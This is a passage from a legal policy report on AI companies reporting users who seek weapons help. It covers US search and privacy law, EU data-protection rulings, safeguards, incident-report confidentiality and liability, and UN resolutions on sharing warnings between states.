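Even if the Fourth Amendment protects chats, it restricts only the government. In *Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look at what the employees had already seen, because they learned nothing new by doing so. By the same logic, a developer that reads chats for its own reasons and sends some to the police does not violate the amendment, and officers may read what its reviewer read.

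Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that only software has examined. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026) summarises the split. Two courts let police open a file without a warrant if it exactly matches an image that the company's staff have seen before. Three others require a warrant, including the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), where an officer opened email attachments that nobody at Google had viewed. The D.C. Circuit did not choose a side, because Google's tool also flags altered videos and no court it knew of had extended the exception for exact matches to inexact ones.

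A weapons request never has an exact match of this kind, because each user words it differently. Identifying online drug dealing also depends heavily on context. *Digital Dog Sniffers* (Park, 2025) analysed a proposed duty to report it and argued that police should need a warrant unless a person at the company has already read the messages. If courts agree, police would be unable to read most of the 50,000 flags in section 2's example if the company forwarded them all automatically. A reviewer's referral would avoid that problem only for the messages the reviewer had read. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the internet company AOL had matched one image in an email. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children opened the email and looked at three more images, and the Tenth Circuit held that this went beyond AOL's search.

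*Ackerman* also held that the center, though formally a private non-profit, is part of the government or at least its agent. Congress requires it to run the reporting line, pays most of its budget and lets it handle illegal images that nobody else may possess. By the same reasoning, an official AI reporting office would certainly count as governmental.

It is harder to show that the company itself has become the government's agent. In the leading case, *Skinner* (1989), federal rules required railroads to test employees for drugs in some situations and allowed them to do so in others. The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to both kinds of test because the government had encouraged and endorsed the optional ones and wanted to share in the results.

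Defendants have made the same argument about internet companies and mostly lost. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Guard* (2025), a man convicted over images he had shared on the messaging app Kik argued that Kik had searched his account on the state's behalf. Kik checked files against a database from the center, but the law only required it to report what it found, not to search. The defendant also had no evidence that the center controlled or significantly encouraged the scans. *United States v. Rosenow* reached a similar result for Yahoo and Facebook, and *NCMEC CyberTipline Reports and the Fourth Amendment* (Phoebus, 2026), a guide for defence lawyers, lists several more such rulings.

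The Cooper Davis Act, the drug bill that Park studied, expired in January 2025 but would have tested this line. Like the child-abuse law described in section 5, it would have required companies to report but not to search. But reports would have gone straight to the Drug Enforcement Administration, companies could not have "deliberately blind" themselves to obvious violations, and failing to report would have been a crime. Park thinks courts would probably still have treated the companies as private, since they have business reasons to keep drug dealers off their services. If courts decided otherwise, companies would need warrants before searching, and the system would stop working because they would rarely have probable cause that early.

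Section 6's illustrative clause might come even closer to turning a company's searches into government searches. It does not order companies to search either, but the office could test a company's detection and fine it if its reporting regularly failed. A defence lawyer could argue that this is the kind of encouragement and participation that mattered in *Skinner*. A legislature could reduce the risk by letting the office publish its test results but not fine companies for them, though a company that cared little about its reputation could then ignore the results.

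An unlawful search would not necessarily prevent a poisoner's conviction. Courts normally exclude the evidence, but they make exceptions for police who acted in good faith. In the D.C. case, Johnson's 90-month sentence stood because the detective had relied on a magistrate judge who told him he needed no warrant. Police may also search without a warrant in an emergency. The greater danger is that the first major weapons prosecution under a badly drafted law could fail, and companies and police would stop trusting the scheme.

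### What may an American company disclose in an emergency?

The Stored Communications Act, passed in 1986, generally forbids companies to disclose the contents of communications they carry or store for the public, even when the Constitution would allow it. One exception, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8), permits but does not compel a company to disclose contents to a governmental entity if the company believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay.

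The Act does not mention chatbots, but Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it covers both the user's prompts and the model's replies. Courts have long treated what people type into a website as a communication, even though a computer is at the other end. Federal agents cited the Act in a 2025 warrant application for a ChatGPT user's data, though Pfefferkorn admits that an agent may just have copied the wording from a template. An article in Colorado Lawyer also concludes that the Act probably covers chats and therefore stops parties to civil lawsuits from demanding them from OpenAI.

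If this view is right, case B is a reasonable but uncertain fit for the emergency exception. The user has a working method and seems to be buying materials, so a reviewer could honestly believe somebody may die. The "without delay" requirement is harder to meet if the plan might take a year. This could be one reason companies prefer the word "imminent" in their policies. Case A, where the model refused and nothing else looks suspicious, is not an emergency on any normal reading.

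Another exception, 2702(b)(7), lets a company give the police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. A company that runs classifiers to find weapons requests would struggle to argue that it found them inadvertently. It might argue instead that users consented to disclosure when they accepted its terms, but few people read those terms, and a court might reject the argument.

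A duty to report weapons attempts could require a company to report a message that another law forbids it to disclose. Congress avoided this conflict for child-abuse reports by adding them to that law's list of exceptions. Weapons reports would need their own exception.

### What would EU law allow?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to have a legal basis each time it uses personal data. A company that voluntarily reports users to the authorities would probably claim a "legitimate interest" as its basis. But in 2023, ruling on a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that a commercial company cannot in principle claim an interest of its own in collecting users' data to help the police fight crime. It also held that a social network cannot use the need to save lives to justify its collection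 in a purely abstract and preventive way. The Court accepted, however, that a legal obligation could be a basis for such collection.

A reporting duty could therefore have a firmer legal basis in the EU than a voluntary programme. The GDPR's recitals accept that a company may tell the authorities about a possible crime in an individual case, so a single referral in case B is probably lawful already. Constant monitoring whose main purpose is to find people to refer is harder to justify. A developer would do better to say that it monitors chats to stop its model from giving dangerous help, which is true and is part of its own business.

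A company's records of its suspicions may also fall under Article 10 of the GDPR, which lets private companies handle data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where a law authorises it and protects the people concerned. Lawyers can argue about whether a reviewer's suspicion counts as such data, but a list of suspected poisoners comes close enough that a careful legislature would expressly authorise companies to keep one. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, which is a strong reason to have a person approve each report.

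The EU's ePrivacy Directive forbids companies to intercept messages without consent or legal authority, and in 2021 the EU had to pass a temporary exception so that messaging services could keep looking for child abuse material. These rules protect communication between people, so they probably don't apply to an ordinary chat with a model, though they might if the model were part of a group conversation. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and personal data in either case.

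The Court of Justice has used the Charter to strike down broad surveillance. In 2014 it annulled an EU law that made telecoms companies keep data about everyone's calls and emails. Two years later it ruled that states could not require "general and indiscriminate" retention of such data to fight crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) it allowed states to order automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data, but only during a genuine and serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable, and with review by a court or independent body. These cases concerned data about who contacted whom, when and from where. Chats are content, and the Court said in 2015 that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy.

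A law that ordered companies to permanently scan every conversation for weapons plans would be hard to defend under these rulings. Its defenders could argue that the authorities would receive only a few suspicious chats. They could also cite a 2022 ruling in which the Court upheld the automated screening of air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. At least five in six of the people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The Court still accepted the system, partly because a person had to check each match before the authorities acted on it. It also ruled out self-learning software that changes its criteria without human control.

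That ruling helps only partly. Airlines hand over names, routes and payment details, while a chatbot company holds records of what people think. Section 2's classifier was also wrong about 529 of every 530 users it flagged, compared with five in six for the airline data. A duty to report what a company has already found in its own safety work is much easier to defend, because the state does not order the search.

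### Is it proportionate to report cases A and B?

Courts in Europe ask whether a measure serves an important aim, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to the individual. Preventing a chemical or biological attack is an important aim, and states must protect potential victims' right to life.

Naming the user in case A would probably fail the second test. The government may want to know how many people ask about a toxin and whether models refuse, but it could learn both from anonymous totals. A name would be useful only for the very few users who are planning an attack, and nothing in case A distinguishes them from novelists. The company could keep the account under review and report the user if more serious signs appeared.

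In case B, the less intrusive options don't work. Totals would reach the office months later, and closing the account would not stop the purchases. Only someone who can find the user can stop them. A notice that names the user, gives the reasons and includes the relevant messages therefore seems proportionate, provided the police begin with a quiet check. Handing over three years of chats about the user's marriage and health would be much harder to justify.

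Some cases fall between the two, such as the ChatGPT users in 2025 who got accurate answers about poisons but apparently showed no intent to hurt anyone. The report to the regulator suggested in section 6 would cover the model's answer without naming the user. The company could also keep the conversation for a few months in case the police come across the same person in another way. Keeping it would be a small intrusion, although a user who was only curious might still resent it.

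### Which safeguards answer which objections?

| Objection | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Lawful questions will lead to reports | A high threshold, such as signs of intent plus a step towards a weapon |
| Software misreads fiction, research and jokes | A trained person reads the exchange before any report |
| The police receive someone's whole private life | Data minimisation: the notice includes only the user's identity, the grounds and the relevant messages |
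| An innocent person stays on file | Fixed deletion dates |
| The police use the report for something unrelated | Legal limits on later use |
| The user never finds out and cannot complain | Delayed notice and an independent complaints body |
| Nobody knows how often companies are wrong | Independent audits |

The reporting threshold protects privacy the most, because the other safeguards mainly limit the damage after a mistake. Human review also intrudes on privacy. In section 2's example, strangers would read the chats of about 50,000 innocent people a year to spare nearly all of them a police check. Most users would probably accept that if they understood the alternative, but companies should still limit how far back in a conversation a reviewer can read without a reason.

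Data minimisation conflicts with detection more directly, because a company can spot a plan that develops slowly only if it keeps old conversations and connects them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* finds a similar tension between privacy and laws that make chatbots detect suicidal users. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, a criticism of a bill on teenagers' accounts, warns that compulsory archives of conversations would become targets for hackers, identity thieves and civil litigants. One compromise is for companies to preserve only conversations that a reviewer has judged suspicious, and to give the police only the relevant messages until they have a warrant for the rest. This also suits American law, since officers would receive only what the reviewer had read.

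Limits on later use matter because police can search an archive for people they don't yet suspect. In the 2025 investigation that Pfefferkorn describes, agents knew neither the suspect's name nor his account. He had told an undercover investigator about some of his prompts, including one on what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and agents used those prompts in a warrant to identify him, according to the Congressional Research Service. That search was narrow, and the suspected crime was child exploitation. A later warrant might cover everyone who typed the name of a particular toxin in a given month. Pfefferkorn reports that another broad kind of request, for the phones near a crime scene, grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States. A reporting law could forbid the police to use a notice, or the conversations that companies preserve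 because of it, for anything except threats to life. A later legislature could repeal that limit, which is one reason to set deletion dates as well.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which obtained the Irish figures in section 5, found that police kept data on people even after clearing them. Deleting weapons reports as soon as police clear someone would go too far, though, because a person cleared in March who asked an AI for weapons help again in May would look like a new case. A reasonable limit might follow the Court of Justice's 2022 ruling, which let authorities keep every air passenger's data for six months, but not for five years if the passenger showed no sign of being a risk.

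Immediate notice would warn a real poisoner, so notice has to come later. Under American wiretap law, a judge already has the target told within 90 days after the wiretap ends, unless there is good cause to wait longer. A reporting law could copy this rule and count the 90 days from when the police close the file. EFF wants companies to tell users before complying with a government demand, so that users can challenge it in court. That makes sense for most demands but would defeat the purpose in case B.

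Notice is of little use to users who have no remedy. Section 6's clause would stop them from suing over an honest mistake, so they would need another way to get the record corrected. The complaints body could also make the company reconsider a ban after the police had cleared the user, which would have helped the father in San Francisco.

An audit could show how many referrals are right. If an auditor checked a random 100 of a company's 600 referrals and found real danger in 15, the true rate would probably be between 9% and 23%. Sampling the cases that reviewers dismissed would be just as useful, because otherwise a company could improve its score by reporting almost nobody. The auditor, too, would have to read private chats, but only a few hundred.

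### Services that keep no data

All of these safeguards apply only when a company has something to report. EFF and Pfefferkorn urge AI companies to store less, so that the government has less to demand. Google did this with location history by moving the records onto users' phones, and a warrant to Google for that data now yields nothing. Some AI developers already let certain business customers have their exchanges deleted almost immediately. A service could go further and encrypt chats so that its own staff can't read them.

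Such a service's model could still refuse dangerous requests, and software could block a conversation in progress without saving it. But nobody could review the chat afterwards, see a pattern over several weeks or tell the police who was buying materials. The illustrative clause covers only companies that can read users' requests, so it would exempt a fully encrypted service. It would cover a company that could read the chats but deleted them within seconds, though that company would rarely have anything to report.

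A legislature could close this gap by making every service keep readable records for a while. That would be close to the general retention that the Court of Justice has rejected, and it would expose every user's private conversations to find a few attackers. The Cooper Davis Act raised a similar dispute on a smaller scale. Critics feared that officials would treat encryption as deliberate blindness, and the House version of the bill added a clause to protect it. If a weapons law also protected encryption, careful attackers could move to encrypted services, along with people who just wanted privacy, though nobody yet knows how many of either would.

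## Can reports be made without exposing trade secrets or weapons knowledge?

Reports can mostly avoid exposing trade secrets or weapons knowledge, because the people who need a report quickly can act without its most dangerous parts. In case B, the model has given useful help with a toxin and the user seems to be buying materials. To find that user, police need a name and a list of purchases, but not the recipe, the trick that got past the model's safeguards, or the code of the classifier that missed it.

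A few people will need those things later, and how to protect them depends on what the company fears. A competitor might copy its technology, a business customer might accuse it of breaking a promise of secrecy, a victim's lawyer or a regulator might use the report against it, or a would-be poisoner might read the report and repeat what worked. Companies tend to call all of this "confidential", but the risks need different protections. A rule against publishing a report doesn't prevent its use in court, and hiding the company's source code doesn't prevent harm from a leaked recipe.

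### What investigators need in case B

Trade secrets are the easiest to protect. They are valuable because competitors don't know them, and they include a model's weights and the way a company trained its classifier. A report on case B has to identify the model and the safeguard that failed. A regulator could learn a lot from the sentence "The classifier mistook the request for a question about pest control," which reveals very little that a competitor could use. The company can keep its code unless engineers need it to reproduce the failure.

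Reproducing an incident takes much more detail if the model was working as an agent. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to list what a report on an attack against an agent might contain, including the agent's memory, its tools and its degree of autonomy. If the agent in case B had looked for suppliers itself, investigators would want the same records, which reveal much about how the company built its product. Pustozerova and colleagues add that nobody has settled whether such reports are for documenting an incident, reproducing it or proving something in court. Anyone drafting a reporting rule would have to settle the purpose before deciding how much detail to require.

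When a user reaches the model through another company's app, a report could expose that company's secrets. Suppose the app is for laboratory staff, and its maker wrote private instructions for the model. The police need the name of the app's maker, which may be the only company that knows who the user is, but not its instructions or anything about its other users. A legal duty to report makes it easier for the developer to disclose the name, because commercial contracts usually allow disclosures that the law requires. A developer that volunteers the name might be in breach of its contract.

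Editing a report can't stop it from being used as evidence against the company, because the regulator needs the damaging details. It needs to know when the software flagged the account, when a reviewer read the conversation and whether anyone had warned of the weakness before. If 19 days passed between the flag and the review, that delay is the most useful fact in the report, both to the regulator and to a lawyer suing on behalf of someone poisoned in the meantime. Only a rule limiting how courts and regulators may use the report can protect the company.

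The most dangerous material in a report is the conversation itself, because it may contain a weapon recipe that can't be recalled once it leaks. If a jailbreak leaks, the company can repair its safeguard, though the same jailbreak may work on other companies' models in the meantime. Officers about to enter the user's home can work from a specialist's summary instead of the conversation, such as "the method would probably work, and the fumes are dangerous". Statistics also need some care. Section 6's illustrative clause would have companies report how often their models helped, by type of weapon. If the government published those figures for each company, an attacker could look up which chatbot to try.

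The table shows one way to divide the record of case B.

| Part of the record | Police | Regulator's specialists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's identity | In full | Withheld | Withheld |
| Suspected purchases | In full | Summarised | Withheld |
| Model's answer about the toxin | Summarised | Shown in a secure setting | Withheld |
| How the user got past the safeguards | Withheld | Shown in a secure setting | General type, after a repair |
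| Classifier's code and settings | Withheld | Shown in a secure setting, if needed | Withheld |
| Business customer | Named if it can identify the user | Named | Withheld |
| When the company noticed and what it did | Dates only | In full | Summarised |

Work on detecting dangerous nuclear requests suggests that this kind of division is practical. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, developed a classifier for such requests. The agency could not share classified designs, so it supplied a list of warning signs. Anthropic tested the classifier on invented conversations instead of handing over its users' chats. The classifier caught about 95% of the dangerous conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones, though real conversations are probably harder to classify.

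### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Final reports under the EU's Code of Practice include the model's answers, so the AI Office could receive working instructions for a weapon. Article 78 of the EU AI Act governs what happens to them.

The article binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act. They must protect the trade secrets and confidential business information of any person or company, including a developer's customers. They must also protect public and national security interests, which a recipe for a toxin would affect. They may request only the data that is "strictly necessary" to assess a risk and exercise their powers, and they must protect it with effective cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it.

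In *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025), Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues that this protects companies too well because regulators will have to fight for access, companies can object with little evidence, and the Act has no procedure for settling such disputes. The missing procedure is a real gap, but the "strictly necessary" test limits what authorities may ask for and doesn't give companies a right to refuse. The gap matters even less for serious-incident reports, which companies must send without being asked. The Act's confidentiality article also doesn't affect duties to provide information under national criminal law, and it leaves authorities free to issue warnings. The AI Office could therefore alert other developers to a jailbreak.

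Gauci's more useful point is that publishing something differs from showing it to a regulator in confidence, and that the danger of copying comes mostly from publication. He cites a February 2025 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit-scoring company could not refuse to explain its method just by calling it a trade secret, and that an authority or a court had to weigh the claim. He would give companies 30 days to justify secrecy, after which regulators could examine the material in a secure facility. That period is sensible for a dispute over a classifier's code but far too long for anything the police need in case B.

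### Public-records exemptions in the American states

California, New York and Illinois all exempt reports of critical safety incidents from their public-records laws, so officials can refuse a journalist who asks for one. The text from the New York State Senate also exempts copies that the state's AI office sends to other government bodies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also exempts auditors' notes and employees' reports.

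Officials can still pass the reports on. In California, they must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's officials may consider such risks but don't have to.

The public gets only a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. California's first is due in January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by January 2029. All three must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Even without names, readers could often guess whose model an incident involved, because there are so few candidates. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers under California's law in January 2026, OpenAI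 and xAI.

A blanket exemption also seems excessive for such short reports, which a company can write without revealing how its model works. The same laws require more openness about safety frameworks, which large developers must publish. Developers may redact only what is necessary, must explain the redactions as far as they safely can, and must keep the full version for five years. A legislature could apply the same rules to incident reports, but delay publication until the police have finished their work.

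The exemptions give almost no protection to a company that fears a lawsuit. They apply to requests from the public, and don't in themselves prevent a court from ordering the company or the state to produce a report. New York's law expressly preserves people's existing rights and remedies, and the reporting section of California's law doesn't bar the use of reports in court.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

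Companies can also warn each other without going through a government. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a sharing agreement in March 2025 (section 1) that lets them use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and detecting threats. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and keep them from breaking competition law.

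In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how companies were using the agreement. In May 2026 the Forum reported that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no examples, so outsiders still can't tell how much the agreement helps.

The agreement would cover a jailbreak used in case B, but it is doubtful whether it would cover the user's details (section 1). It lists "potential threat actors", but only in connection with threats to the models themselves. Somebody who tricks a model might count as manipulating it, but somebody who simply asks a question and gets an answer probably wouldn't. The list of permitted uses doesn't mention telling the police, so a company that learned about the user from a competitor might have to argue that a referral counts as "incident response". It would be better to settle this in the agreement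 before the first such case.

### Who should be kept out?

The industry's case for confidentiality is mainly about trust. The Forum argues that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or lawsuits, or helps their rivals. It warns in particular against arrangements in which sharing a warning triggers a duty to report. A developer that told its competitors about a jailbreak could be admitting to a reportable near miss, and next time it might fix the problem without telling them.

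Governments also lose secrets. Some experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues worried that reports would leak, or that attackers would target the reporting system itself. Both have happened to similar systems. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses, though the agency found no evidence that they took anything. In 2020 journalists published stories based on more than 2,000 leaked suspicious activity reports from banks, and the Treasury official who leaked them later went to prison. These cases are a strong reason to leave recipes for weapons out of routine reports, but a much weaker reason not to send reports at all.

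Keeping safety information secret can also lead to deaths. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. If an AI company finds a dangerous jailbreak and tells nobody, its competitors likewise get no warning.

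A report to a government does little good if the office that receives it can't act on it. Arnold and Llerena point out that producing the information is most of the cost, so leaving it with a state agency that has little authority wastes most of the benefit. That could happen in California, where LawAI finds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

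Arnold and Llerena also want more public scrutiny. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, outside experts and employees of rival companies asked many of the questions that helped people understand it. Public scrutiny would work less well for case B, because outsiders couldn't judge the model's answer without reading the recipe. But they could ask why a review took 19 days. A short public account with dates would let them do that without helping a poisoner.

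Employees provide another check, and California protects those who tell the authorities that their company has failed to report an incident. But this protection doesn't cover contractors, who do much of the safety testing, and the state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. An employee can also sue the company, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

Illinois already has a workable model for the most sensitive records. It lets developers require auditors to read documents on the company's premises, without copying them or taking notes. A government specialist could read the conversation in case B the same way. However, the company controls the record and might edit it beforehand. A law could reduce that risk by requiring the company to send a digital fingerprint of the full conversation with its first notice. If anyone later changed a single word, the fingerprint would no longer match.

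### Does protection from liability produce candid reports?

*Beyond Training* (2026) relays the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should copy aviation by separating incident reports from liability and having an independent body investigate. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also cite aviation's confidential reporting scheme and its limited immunity. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) suggests protecting reports that Indian telecoms companies make in good faith.

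The American aviation scheme described in section 6 grew out of the TWA crash. The regulator had NASA run the scheme because it expected pilots to be more open with an agency that couldn't suspend their licences. A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days generally escapes a fine or suspension, although the regulator can still record a violation. Pilots have sent a great many reports, but the total doesn't show how many they would have sent without the protection.

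Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment for the mistakes they reported, and they filed about 15 reports a year. A new law then made reporting compulsory, kept reports confidential, and protected people who filed promptly unless they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the following year. It is hard to say how much of the increase came from the protection rather than the requirement to report, and many of the extra reports probably concerned minor events. The EU adopted a similar combination of compulsory reporting and protection for all its members in 2014.

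Legal protection has a poorer record when companies have no duty to report. A 2015 American law shielded companies from lawsuits over sharing signs of cyberattacks with the government. Participation in the main federal system for sharing this information fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. Companies that don't fear a lawsuit may still see no reason to spend time on a report.

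The aviation scheme protects pilots from the regulator, but doesn't stop the families of crash victims from suing an airline. It also excludes accidents and crimes, and NASA passes information about those to the authorities with the names attached. A similar scheme for case B would give the police the user's name and treat a company leniently if it promptly admitted that its safeguard had failed. The White House's advice of November 2026 on easing regulatory liability is closer to this than to immunity from lawsuits. The aviation scheme offers very little support for protecting a developer from lawsuits by the people injured in case C.

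### What injured people would lose

Suppose case B becomes case C because the police arrive too late, the victims have a $20 million claim against the developer, and the company's report would raise their chance of winning from 25% to 40%. Keeping the report out of court would then cost them $3 million on average. They might accept that if the protection led to franker reports that stopped other attacks, but it would have to prevent one attack in five for victims as a group to break even. Without the protection, victims of five such attacks would on average recover $40 million of their $100 million in losses, leaving them $60 million short. With it, victims of four attacks would recover $20 million of $80 million and be short by the same amount. Those who were still injured would be worse off than without the protection.

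A narrower rule does less harm to victims. American law protects the reports that hospitals send to patient-safety organisations, but not the patient's original medical record. Similarly, lawyers in a damages case can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash, though they can use its staff's factual reports. An equivalent rule for chatbot companies would protect their analysis of what went wrong but leave the conversation, the flags and the dates available to the court. Engineers could then write frankly about a bad decision, and victims could still prove when the company knew.

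Companies may also overestimate the legal cost of candour. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault, new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, according to a 2010 study. The study covered only one hospital system, and claims may have been falling for other reasons. A mass poisoning would also bring far larger claims than most medical errors, and a law that only protected reports would not give victims the explanation or offer of money that the Michigan patients received.

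If a law did protect reports, victims would depend heavily on the original records. Section 6's illustrative clause requires companies to preserve conversations for only a year, but people in California generally have two years to sue over an injury. A company could follow the clause and still delete the evidence before a victim had found a lawyer. Companies should therefore keep the records behind any protected report at least until the deadline for suing has passed.

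## How could states share these reports with each other?

A developer in one country can have a user in a second who plans to poison people in a third. The police who receive the developer's report can't visit a user abroad, so they have to pass the report on. The closest thing to an international duty to share such reports is a 2001 UN resolution on terrorism, which is vague about when and how states should do it. Under Resolution 1540, the UN resolution on weapons, states report on their laws rather than on individual plots.

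### What states tell the UN under Resolution 1540

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every member state. It was reacting partly to the exposure of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer whose network had sold nuclear technology through countries with weak export laws. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004) contains three main duties:

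- States must not support non-state actors that try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- They must pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring or using such weapons, and against attempting or assisting any of this.
- They must control materials, equipment and technology that could go into such weapons, for example by guarding stocks and licensing exports.

A non-state actor can be one person acting without any state's authority, so a lone poisoner may qualify. The resolution doesn't mention radiological weapons, one of the four CBRN categories.

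States have to outlaw attempts, so police in most countries should have some legal basis for acting on a report about case B, in which the model gave useful help with a toxin and the user seems to be buying materials. But a state can pass the necessary laws without telling another state about a particular attempt.

Under Resolution 1540, states report to the 1540 Committee, which consists of the Security Council's fifteen members. The resolution called for a first report within six months on the "steps they have taken or intend to take", so the reports list statutes, licensing rules and border controls. The Committee's experts enter these measures in a matrix for each country. An X in the matrix means that the state has taken steps on a requirement, but not necessarily that it has met the requirement in full, according to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540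 (2004)*. Its *1540 Matrices* adds that the matrices are for arranging assistance and not for measuring compliance.

This approach suits the problem the Council had in mind. A country with no export-control law needs help drafting one, and it will probably admit the gap more readily to a body that can't punish it. But the Committee does not impose sanctions, investigate or prosecute, so if a government sent it an urgent warning about a poisoner, the people who received it would have no power to act.

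According to a United Nations account of the Committee's work, 185 states have filed a first report and eight have not. Counting later additions, states have sent 539 reports in two decades, or about three per reporting state. Only two states added information in the year the account covers. That pace is acceptable for legislation, which changes slowly, but would be far too slow for warnings.

The Committee's original term was at most two years, but the Council has kept renewing it. In November 2022 the Council unanimously extended the mandate to 30 November 2032, with a full review after five years (United Nations, 2022). Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) describes the negotiations before that vote as difficult.

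The Committee has also been short of people. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, describes the annual briefing to the Council in March 2026. The United States gave the briefing as that month's president because the Council had not yet appointed its committee chairs for the year. Several members asked the Council to fill vacancies in the Committee's group of up to nine experts.

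According to the same newsletter, 157 states had named a national point of contact for the resolution by March. These officials work on implementation, and the resolution doesn't require them to be available around the clock, but states could use the list of contacts to start a warning system.

### The early-warning duty in Resolution 1373

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)*, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, requires all states to do what is needed to prevent terrorism, including exchanging information to give other states "early warning". This duty is binding and applies before anyone is hurt, so it comes close to requiring governments to report suspicions to each other.

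A later paragraph is more specific but weaker. In it, the Council "calls upon" states to exchange operational information faster, including on terrorists' movements, their use of communications technologies, and the threat posed by their possession of weapons of mass destruction. Lawyers usually read "calls upon" as encouragement.

Resolution 1373 sets no deadline, standard form or contact point for warnings, and it doesn't define terrorism. A government that waited a month before warning its neighbour could still claim to have exchanged information. The duty probably wouldn't cover someone who wanted to poison a former business partner abroad. States report to a second committee on the measures they have taken to implement the resolution, but not on the warnings they have given, so outsiders can't tell how well they comply.

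The Council might struggle to make the duty more precise. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that members were set to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years on the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks. The talks were reportedly tense, with disagreement over the groups it named and new language on technology. A presidential statement isn't binding, and a binding text on AI would probably be harder to agree on.

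### Three channels that already work

Governments already warn each other about epidemics through the International Health Regulations, about nuclear accidents through a 1986 convention, and about stolen radioactive material through a database run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

| | International Health Regulations | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | IAEA Incident and Trafficking Database |
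|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Voluntary |
| Trigger | Event that may become an international health emergency | Accident with an actual or likely release that could affect another state's safety | Theft, loss, smuggling or other unauthorised handling of radioactive material, including failed attempts |
| Deadline | 24 hours after assessment | "Forthwith" | None binding |
| Recipient | World Health Organization (WHO) | States at risk and the IAEA | IAEA, which informs participating states |
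| Confidentiality | WHO generally withholds early notifications from other states | Free use, unless the sender gives the information in confidence | Details for governments, summaries for the public |
| Record | Repeated delays, little published data | Few tests, and an unexplained release in 2017 | More than 4,200 incidents from 1993 to 2023 |

The health regulations have the most detailed procedure. A Dutch treaty publication, Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Statuut van de Wereldgezondheidsorganisatie*, reproduces the articles that WHO's members amended in 2024. A state first asks four questions about an event, including whether it is serious and whether it might spread abroad. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours. If WHO hears about an outbreak from someone else, it asks the state concerned, which has 24 hours to give an initial reply. Every state needs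 a focal point that WHO can reach at all times.

A state can take up to three days to report an event, because the 24-hour limit starts only after the assessment. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, a paper on the regulations' timetable, points out that the assessment itself can take up to 48 hours. Officials may also need to get approval within those 24 hours. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, for example, requires the health ministry to sign off a notification before it goes to WHO.

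States have often been slow to answer WHO's requests for information. On 1 January 2020 WHO asked China about cases of pneumonia in Wuhan, and China provided information two days later. In a 2024 report to its members, WHO said that these delays had continued. At the 2026 World Health Assembly, Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked for more information about requests that states had not addressed within 24 hours, and why.

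*Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks*, a study of 322 outbreak reports from 2003 to mid-2009, found that WHO published its reports about four days later on average than ProMED-mail, an online service that circulates early reports of disease. This gives an idea of the delay but doesn't measure compliance directly, because WHO's own checks took some of that time and the current duty began only in 2007.

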